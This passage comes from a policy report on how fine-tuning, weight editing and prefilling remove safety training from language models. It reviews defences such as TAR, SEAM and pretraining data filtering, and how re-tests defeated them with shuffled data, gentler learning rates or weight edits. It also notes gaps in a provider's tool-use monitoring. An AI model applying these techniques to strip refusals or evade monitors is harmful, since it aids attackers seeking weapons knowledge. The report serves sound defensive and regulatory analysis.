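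The choice of interface can also matter, because a test through the ordinary app would miss differences in how OpenAI monitors Astra. OpenAI watches Astra's tool use for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and in most products it can pause the conversation. It doesn't run this monitor in one programming interface, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. In another, some requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation.

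### Fine-tuning as a service

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service upload training examples but never receive the model's weights. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan and colleagues used a weaker model to generate 340 harmful examples, then uploaded them to OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4. The fine-tuned model fulfilled about 95 percent of harmful requests and remained about as useful as before on ordinary tasks. Together with the even cheaper attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier, this result showed that keeping the weights secret does not protect safety training if customers can train the model on whatever they like.

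Providers can check both a customer's training data and the resulting model. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it announced that its moderation filter and a checker based on GPT-4 would screen the training examples. Its later developer guide described a further test of every fine-tuned model, covering several categories of harm, before anyone could use it. If the model failed too often in any category, OpenAI would block its deployment.

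Research has found limits to what screening training data can catch, so testing the finished copy is the more important check. This is particularly true for accidental damage, because harmless examples can also weaken refusals. The provider can also keep its usual filters running around the copy. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's filters are separate from the model. A customer who had trained away a copy's refusals would therefore still have to get past filters like these.

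The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate. It doesn't report how many hours such attacks take or how often they succeed, so there is less recent public evidence on fine-tuning than on prompts. A cautious rule would treat each fine-tuned copy as part of the provider's system and require the provider to keep the same filters around it and repeat the refusal test before deploying it.

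### Judging a system over time and weights once

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company responded to a reported jailbreak of a model it hosts. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the U.S. government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding, and restored access on 1 July.

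Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but the disagreement showed that governments and companies had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. The total sets a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0 whatever its other scores. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would be level 0 today because scanners detect it.

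Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. One listed reason to raise it is that no fix is available in the near term, which would be true of every jailbreak of published weights but only occasional jailbreaks of a hosted model.

Because providers keep control of hosted systems after release, a rule could require regular outside testing of the system as customers receive it. It could also give the provider 14 days after a confirmed universal jailbreak to block the jailbreak or suspend the affected service. Anthropic took longer than that to restore Fable 5 but would have complied, because the model was offline in the meantime. The number of days is arbitrary, but a regulator could check compliance from dated records.

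Such a rule would also have to make companies let someone verify the fix. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration error in the version it supplied prevented the UK AI Security Institute from confirming that the final version worked. Outsiders also need a way to report problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

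None of this helps with a downloaded model. The regulator has to test the weights before release, without the filters, and the result has to hold for as long as people keep copies. A hosted system and its weights can be judged very differently, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the hosted system. When OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards, the model refused only 10.3 percent of a set of adversarial prompts seeking severe biological help. OpenAI had generated those prompts to beat its earlier models, so the figure doesn't measure refusals in ordinary use, and the two tests used different attacks. But if OpenAI published Sol's weights, users would get the model without those safeguards and could also fine-tune it.

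In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises a voluntary federal review that apparently exempts open-weight models. He argues that they should go through the same review as closed models, partly because fine-tuning can remove safety training from both. He is right that easy removal is a poor reason to skip the review. However, using the same test of resistance to removal would be too lenient for open weights, because a hosted provider can screen fine-tuning and filter the resulting model's outputs. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 only as a hosted model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Even if the two versions were identical, a pass for the hosted system could not count as a pass for the weights.

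## Experiments on training that is meant to resist removal

Ordinary safety training gives the developer of an open-weight model little to show a regulator, because a few dollars of fine-tuning can remove it. Researchers have tried to make it last longer, mostly by anticipating the attack during training. Their methods resisted many of the attacks they anticipated. When other researchers re-tested the methods, small changes to the attack were often enough to defeat them, and the defences that resisted best had made their models much less useful.

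### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced in 2024, puts a model through many rehearsed attacks before release. It works in five steps:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. This can be standard training to refuse, or a method that scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads about a dangerous subject.
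2. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. The training algorithm measures how far the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy and works out which changes to the weights would reduce the failure.
4. It also measures how well the original, unattacked model still handles harmless text.
5. It adjusts the original model to improve on both counts. The developer then discards the attacked copy and returns to step 2.

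In symbols, TAR looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*a* × E[*T*(attack(*θ*), *D*₁)] + *b* × *R*(*θ*, *D*₂).

Here attack(*θ*) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks the developer simulates. *T*, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy still behaves safely on a set of dangerous examples, *D*₁. *R*, the retain loss, is low when the unattacked model still works well on a set of harmless text, *D*₂. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each loss counts. The TAR experiments used 4 and 1 for dangerous biology, and 0.1 and 1 for refusals.

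The retain loss has two parts of its own:

*R*(*θ*, *D*₂) = E[*P*(*θ*, *x*) + ‖*h*(*θ*, *x*) − *h*(*θ*₀, *x*)‖²],

where E is now the average over the harmless texts *x* in *D*₂. *P* is the model's error in predicting the text. The rest is the squared distance between the model's internal activity *h* on that text and the activity of the model from step 1, whose weights are *θ*₀. It penalises the model for drifting away from the way it used to process harmless text.

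In step 3, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes what change would improve the attacked copy and makes the same change to the original. This is an approximation, because any change to the original weights would also change all 64 steps of the attack, and tracing that effect exactly would take too much computing.

The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. When the inventors chose it to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to produce huge errors in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its predictions for the next word as evenly as possible. For refusals, they trained it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

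"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports tests of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The main measure was WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing scores 25 percent. In biology, the undefended model scored 70.5 percent. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent, while models with four other defences averaged between 61 and 66 percent.

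TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, which a rule about safety training would mainly protect. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9 percent with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary safety training. Both rates are far above the 5 percent limit in the sample clause.

### Noise and self-destruction

*Representation Noising* (2024), by Rosati and colleagues, describes a defence meant to remove the information that an attacker would build on. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the training is meant to make the model worse at predicting harmful answers, preserve its abilities on harmless tasks, and push its internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning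 on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that a high learning rate, which makes each training step move the weights further, could break the defence.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, present a self-destructing defence called SEAM. It relies on gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to alter the model's error fastest. SEAM minimises

*L* = *L*₁ + *αL*₂ + *β* cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ),

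where *g*ₐ is the gradient on harmful examples and *g*ᵦ the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes it down, so that a step towards better harmful answers is also a step towards worse ordinary ones. *L*₁ makes harmful answers harder to learn, which forces the attacker to take more of these damaging steps. *L*₂ trains the model to refuse, and *α* and *β* set the balance.

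The standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 training steps, at five learning rates. At the highest learning rate, the defended Llama-2-7B's average score on four exams fell from about 51 percent to below 30 percent, which is close to chance on some of them. Wang and colleagues counted the model as compromised only if its harmfulness score went above 10 percent while its exam average stayed above 30 percent. They report that no attack in their main series met both conditions.

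In another test, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from seven others. At the lowest learning rate, the model's harmfulness score was 11.7 percent and its exam average was 49.7 percent. SEAM still helped, since an undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 27.1 percent under the same attack. But the result suggests that fine-tuning at a low learning rate on categories of harm not covered in training can restore some harmful behaviour without causing the model's general abilities to collapse. Wang and colleagues leave to future research the case of an attacker who seeks one specific harm while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities.

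### Small changes to the same attack

Some of the researchers behind the ten-example attack on Llama 2 re-tested TAR and representation noising, using the defended models that the inventors had published. At the time, TAR's inventors claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a later version of their paper, they claim "hundreds of steps".

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) changed the original tests of these defences, most simply by running the same attack again. The original tests of representation noising presented the harmful examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run produced a model about as harmful as one with no special defence. They also repeated three attacks on TAR, two of which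 had failed in the original tests and one of which had partly succeeded. In all three cases, the best of five runs produced a model that scored above 60 percent on dangerous biology. The best run matters because few attackers would stop after one failure at the prices reported earlier.

TAR seems to have made fine-tuning unstable without removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. In the first few steps of an ordinary attack, the defended model produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the model enough to wreck it. An attack that began more gently avoided this and reliably recovered most of the knowledge.

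Harmless training data could also undo both defences. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the model with representation noising largely went back to answering harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its score on dangerous biology after training on text that TAR's inventors had chosen as safe to retain. As with the unlearning methods described earlier, the information was presumably still in the model. This is also a problem for a rule about accidental removal, since a business with no interest in weapons could undo TAR during ordinary work.

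The format of a test could hide a failure. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing on dangerous biology questions when Qi and colleagues used the standard exam format, but it scored above 45 percent on the same questions when they used the model's chat format and graded its full answers. A revised TAR model did not have this gap but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averaging hid another weakness of TAR, which LoRA attacks had largely broken in the inventors' own tests. Only 2 of the 28 attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues examined used LoRA, so these failures barely affected the average. The pass condition given earlier avoids this problem because it requires every modified copy within budget to pass. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims and cite the TL-15 rating for safes as a model.

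### Longer attacks

An attacker can also keep training. Zloczower and colleagues applied six other defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One, Vaccine, trains a model to keep refusing while the developer disturbs its internal activity. Two others are meant to make the model self-destruct. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates.

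All 72 attacks on defended models left them more harmful than at release, raising their StrongREJECT scores by an average of 0.372 on a scale of 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. Each combination was run only once, and all runs used the same harmful dataset, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

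Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and argue that all share a basic limitation. The designer has to represent the future attacker during training, for example as a small disturbance or a short simulated attack, and a real attacker with the weights can exceed whatever limit the designer chose.

The usefulness limit in a rule is especially important for the two self-destructing defences. With one of them, CTRAP, an attack on Zephyr-7B raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 and lowered the average score on four exams from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about 13 percent. The defence would pass under the sample clause's 10 percent limit, because the attack would not count, but it would fail under a 20 percent limit. In either case the attacker has the same model, which is very harmful and only somewhat worse at exams.

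### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues, whose weight edits removed ordinary refusals in the experiment described earlier, also edited models defended with SEAM and TAR. They also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. They trained their own defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their simulated attacks for TAR lasted 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. The results are therefore better evidence about the methods than about the inventors' own models.

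Editing defeated SEAM almost completely. The attack success rate on three sets of requests rose from 0–2 percent to 73–96 percent, counting a success by any of 96 edited copies. A single edit, chosen beforehand on separate requests, achieved 58, 84 and 8 percent on the three sets. The model did not self-destruct, and its MMLU score went from 63.0 to 61.5 percent. SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the gradient on harmful examples, but this attacker did no training.

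Prefilling alone raised success rates by at most nine percentage points on models of this size. It worked better on smaller models. On a SEAM model with 3 billion weights, prefilling raised the rate from 3 to 20 percent, and combining it with editing raised the rate to 80 percent.

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which adapts rehearsed attacks to weight editing. In each round of training, the algorithm tries an edit at every layer and picks the one that most improves the model's predictions of harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy would predict those answers less well, while continuing to train the original to refuse. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence.

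The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of harmful requests.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 76.6% | 99% |
| Representation noising | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

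ART cut the success of editing by about a third but did not reduce the success of fine-tuning. The best combination still fulfilled at least 43 percent of the requests after either attack. These figures measure only compliance, so some of the fine-tuned copies, particularly those with SEAM, may have given poor answers.

ART also made Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, less helpful. It reduced the success rate of editing from 93 to 49 percent, but the model refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none. Kuo and colleagues describe ART as an initial approach and doubt that any defence can be truly robust while the harmful knowledge remains in the model.

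### Defences published since mid-2026

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, the closest successor to TAR, in June 2026. Its inventors argue that earlier methods rehearsed attacks that were too short. By their analysis, the possible error in the training signal grows with the gap between the number of steps rehearsed and the number in the real attack. PATCHER rehearses 300 steps of full fine-tuning. To save computing, it records the total change in the weights and reuses it for 1,000 steps of defensive training. In its basic form, PATCHER takes a little over twice as long as plain safety training.

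The attack in the main test fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. On one set of requests, the attack success rate was 18.2 percent with PATCHER and 56.0 percent with plain safety training. This advantage mostly disappeared when the harmful examples came from a different collection, Toxic-DPO, where the rates were 71.4 percent with PATCHER and 76.1 percent with plain safety training. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker used more data. Extending the rehearsals beyond 300 steps helped little.

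The same experiment included TAR, which did worse than plain safety training, with an attack success rate of 91.2 percent in the main test. The researchers who ran the experiment had invented a rival method and had less reason to tune TAR well, so this figure deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the earlier re-tests.

"Model immunization" is a group of methods that try to make a model hard to train for chosen harmful abilities but easy to train for everything else. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) re-tested existing methods, varying the harmful data, the fine-tuning method and the model's starting point one at a time. The defences were fitted too closely to the attack used in their training, which made them look stronger than they were. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from the same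 month, introduces a new method and reports good protection against harmful fine-tuning. It acknowledges that the protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the training examples, and that stronger fine-tuning can still reduce safety.

Several other new defences are meant to resist weight editing. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tests teaching the model more ways to begin a refusal. With 8 different openings, editing lowered the refusal rate by as much as 55 percentage points during training. With 16, the largest drop was 37.5 points. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the pattern of internal activity that editors look for. This improved refusals after editing by only 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B. The gain on Gemma-2-9B was 14.7 points, but with a greater loss of usefulness.

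Some older methods have larger reported gains. Young describes one that cut the success rate of editing on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 percent, and another that limited the drop in refusals to at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for ordinary models. But Young warns that these defences mostly counter edits that target a single pattern. They may be ineffective against newer methods such as ARA.

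Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, instead change how the model is released, so that users can train most of the weights but must keep a small component that blocks harmful training. This may suit a provider that controls how people run the model. It would not do much for a model that people download, because someone with all the weights on their own computer can presumably replace that component.

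Outside researchers do not yet seem to have re-tested any of the defences that first appeared after May 2026. A regulator should give these defences' results about as much weight as TAR's deserved in 2024, before Qi and colleagues examined it.

### What resistance has cost

Two defences, TAR and VAA, have partly held against attacks that their inventors did not prepare for. In the main editing experiment by Kuo and colleagues, editing succeeded on one set of requests 26 percent of the time against TAR and 85 percent against ordinary safety training. This result is fragile, since the later comparison in the table above, with the same base model and requests, gives 83 percent for TAR, presumably because the set-up was different. VAA was one of six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 in more than 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, but VAA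 did not hold up as well on the other three models.

Both successful defenses greatly reduced the model's ability before any attack. The TAR model scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, against 68.0 percent for the undefended model. Since guessing scores 25 percent, it had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. VAA reduced Zephyr's exam average from 0.664 to 0.425. These losses also make the apparent resistance harder to interpret, because a model that is worse at everything will also be worse at producing harmful answers. They are another reason for a rule to include the separate test of ordinary usefulness suggested earlier.

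The TAR paper reported a smaller but still substantial loss in its own tests, an average of 10.6 percentage points on harmless exam subjects. The refusal version scored 6.3 on a test of conversation, down from 8.1. *HARC* (2026), which introduced a new method of safety training in July, offers a reason why resistance and usefulness conflict. Its method changes only a small part of the model's internal activity, which preserves the model's abilities and avoids needless refusals but leaves an attacker little to undo. The defence collapsed after about 160 harmful examples, roughly as fast as ordinary safety training. An older method that changes more of the internal activity lasted for about 400. A third lasted longer still but refused so many harmless requests that its resistance had little value.

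The evidence on legitimate fine-tuning is more encouraging, though it comes mostly from the defences' own developers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by SEAM on four harmless tasks. It scored within 1.5 percentage points of the undefended model on three and 3.3 points higher on the fourth. They also trained it on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, which is closer to what a hospital or security firm might need. Mistaken refusals fell from 16 to 8 percent, and the model did not collapse. PATCHER likewise preserved the model's ability to learn mathematics. But these were small models, and Wang and colleagues say that SEAM's effectiveness on very large ones has not yet been validated.

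Defences can therefore make some known attacks more expensive, but so far only slightly. Needing 400 harmful examples instead of 160 would make little difference to the attacker in Volkov's experiment, who used thousands and still spent less than $3 on computing. Even the 3,375-step attacks by Zloczower and colleagues used only 9,000 examples from a public collection. If a legislator required safety training to withstand an attacker with a budget of $1,000, a developer could not rely on any of these methods to comply.

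## Experiments on leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also try to ensure that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, instead of relying on it to refuse, so that someone who removes its safety training gains little. Training a finished model to forget a subject has worked poorly, because a few steps of fine-tuning bring the knowledge back. Leaving the subject out of pre-training has worked better, and in one experiment it withstood far more fine-tuning than any method discussed so far. But later experiments easily reversed it in other models, and it does not stop a user from supplying the missing information.

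### Training a finished model to forget

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 passages about dangerous biology as the material to forget. The methods seemed to work at first. The original model scored 70 percent on the biology part of WMDP, the exam used to test TAR. The treated models' scores ranged from 24 percent to 31 or 32 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

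The researchers then attacked each model with prompts, changes to its internal activity and fine-tuning. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the scores of six models by more than 25 points. After the most effective tampering attack on each model, seven of the eight scored between 57 and 71 percent. The eighth, TAR, scored 36 percent, but it struggled to write fluently and scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, against 7.8 for the original model.

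Of the methods tested, circuit breaking best balanced removing the knowledge with keeping the model useful. It scrambles the model's internal activity when the model processes text about the forbidden subject. Circuit breaking lowered the exam score to 26 percent, but tampering then raised the score to 66 percent.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the material before the model could learn it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter worked in three stages:

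1. An AI model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the target subject, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. A program searched every training document for the terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. A weaker version did the same for most of the training, but in the last 50 billion tokens it used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

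Even the most elaborate version added only 0.83 percent to the computing needed for training. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original WMDP biology questions. They made one version without the 405 questions that three other AI models could answer from the choices alone. In another version, they didn't present the choices together, and measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

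| Model | Biology exam, guessable questions removed | Biology exam, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores on the second exam to close to chance and had little effect on their general ability. But the unfiltered model didn't have much dangerous knowledge to remove. It scored over 20 points lower on the first exam than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, which scored 64.6 percent.

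### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

The main attack fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this attack better than models with circuit breaking, and that filtering outperformed earlier defences by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the filtered knowledge but quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering may therefore suit a rule about accidental tampering particularly well.

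An attack that a model "resisted" may still have achieved something. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say that recovering the lost performance takes roughly 10,000 steps, and estimate that this would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the size of their attack with those in ten earlier studies that tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge. The shortest, by Hu and colleagues (2024), ran for 8 steps, and the longest, by Łucki and colleagues (2024), ran for 3,000. The table shows these two studies and those already discussed in this report. The last column gives the number of steps times the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes in each step.

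| Study | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Steps × batch, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| TAR's inventors | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues' re-test of TAR | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

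The attack on the filtered models ran for ten times as many steps as the one in Qi and colleagues' re-test but processed only about two and a half times as many examples. A rule that states its budget in steps would therefore also have to specify the batch size. The table shows how hard each team attacked but not how soon its attack succeeded, and some of the earlier runs continued long after the defence had failed.

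### Later tests of filtering

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) confirmed that filtering removes knowledge, and found that the effect grows with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual words and phrases worked much better than removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

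The evidence on resistance to fine-tuning is less favourable. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a common unlearning method. Their largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover from filtering out words and phrases as from RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to recover from filtering out whole documents, the method O'Brien and colleagues used.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports an even lower figure. Its model with about a billion weights, trained without the documents most related to medicine, needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is about a three-thousandth of the text used in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues. The two results are hard to compare, because a model can probably learn how medical papers are written well before it learns enough medicine to pass an exam. A developer and a regulator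 who chose different measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested an addition to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. This raised the fine-tuning needed from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, with little loss of general ability. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The trend is promising, but 2.1 million tokens is still a small amount of text, and the largest model tested had only a billion weights.

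Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance for at most $79 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

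The availability of data may matter more than computing power. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text about weapons would be much harder to collect. They point out that the WMDP exams and their accompanying data cost over $200,000 to make, though they acknowledge that nobody has established how good an attacker's data would have to be.

### Larger models and other harms

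Developers already filter the training data of much larger models, but publish little about how they do it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI applied its existing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material to the training data of its gpt-oss models, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. They add that comparisons are difficult because developers often do not report how much data they removed. There is therefore no public test that compares a large modern model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and the result for the model with 6.9 billion weights may not apply to larger models.

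Filtering also seems to work for some harms and not for others. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. They suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not from adopting a manner of responding or a willingness to comply, which it can learn almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that filtering has also failed for some very narrow scientific topics.

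Cyberattack is a harder case than biology because the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. A model that has never read about software flaws would be little help in fixing them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. Its method adds small removable modules to a model during pre-training and directs most of what the model learns from, say, cybersecurity papers into one of them. Deleting that module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could publish the weights without the module and host the full version for approved users.

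In virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, the method worked about as well as filtering. However, Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether the models could attack a computer. They also allowed only about 500,000 tokens of fine-tuning for each subject, and expect more fine-tuning to recover some of the lost ability.

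### Supplying the missing information

A model trained without data on a subject can still answer questions about it if the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

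It is unclear how much this matters in practice. An attacker who can find the right paper could read it without the model, but a capable model might find, combine and explain papers that a novice could not follow. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge might also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

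### A rule about capability instead of training

Suppose a developer thoroughly filters dangerous knowledge out of its training data and releases a model that never refuses a request. A clause requiring "safety training" to survive fine-tuning would give the developer no credit, even if the model's answers about weapons were useless, because the model has no safety training to test.

A developer would get credit for filtering under a clause that limits capability, such as "After any fine-tuning that costs no more than $1,000, the model shall score no more than 40 percent on the test of biological weapons knowledge in Annex C." The developer could comply by filtering, by unlearning if anyone makes it durable, or by releasing a model too weak to be dangerous. The limit on lost usefulness would also matter less, because a model that fine-tuning has wrecked will not score well on a test of knowledge.

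OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss-120b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used its own advanced training methods to fine-tune copies of the model for biological and chemical tasks and for cyber tasks. Its safety advisers concluded that the copies did not reach "High", a level of dangerous capability that OpenAI defines itself. Microsoft's researchers removed the refusals of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with a single training prompt. A model of this kind could therefore fail a rule about refusals but pass one about capability. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

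The test would have to be chosen carefully, because if Annex C used the original WMDP biology questions, a program that knew no biology would exceed the 40 percent limit by always picking the longest answer. The limit would also have to be a fixed score. Researchers measure recovery against an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, but a regulator could not expect a developer to train a second large model for comparison. The clause would have to specify whether the tester may give the model documents or a search tool, since a filtered model that passes without them could fail with them.

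Filtering and refusal training can also work together. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with only medical words and phrases filtered out learned this better than an unfiltered model, but the one trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A capability clause would do little about harms such as harassment, which depend more on whether a model complies than on its knowledge, so the rule would still need a separate clause about refusals.

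## How the test would be run and what a pass would prove

A team has to attack the model and report the result, whether the clause protects refusals or limits dangerous knowledge. A successful attack within the budget proves that the model fails the requirement, because the developer can repeat the attack and confirm the result. A pass is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how many attacks the team tried, how many requests it sent and how accurately it graded the answers.

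### TamperBench as a starting point

The closest thing to a standard test is TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026. In their main experiment, they ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They graded the models' answers with StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. The table gives the average score across the models wherever they report it.

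| Attack | What the tester does | Average harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Fine-tunes on harmful examples framed as educational | 0.84 |
| Harmful, all weights | Fine-tunes every weight on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| Harmful, LoRA | Does the same with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Backdoor | Adds a fixed phrase to each harmful example | 0.79 |
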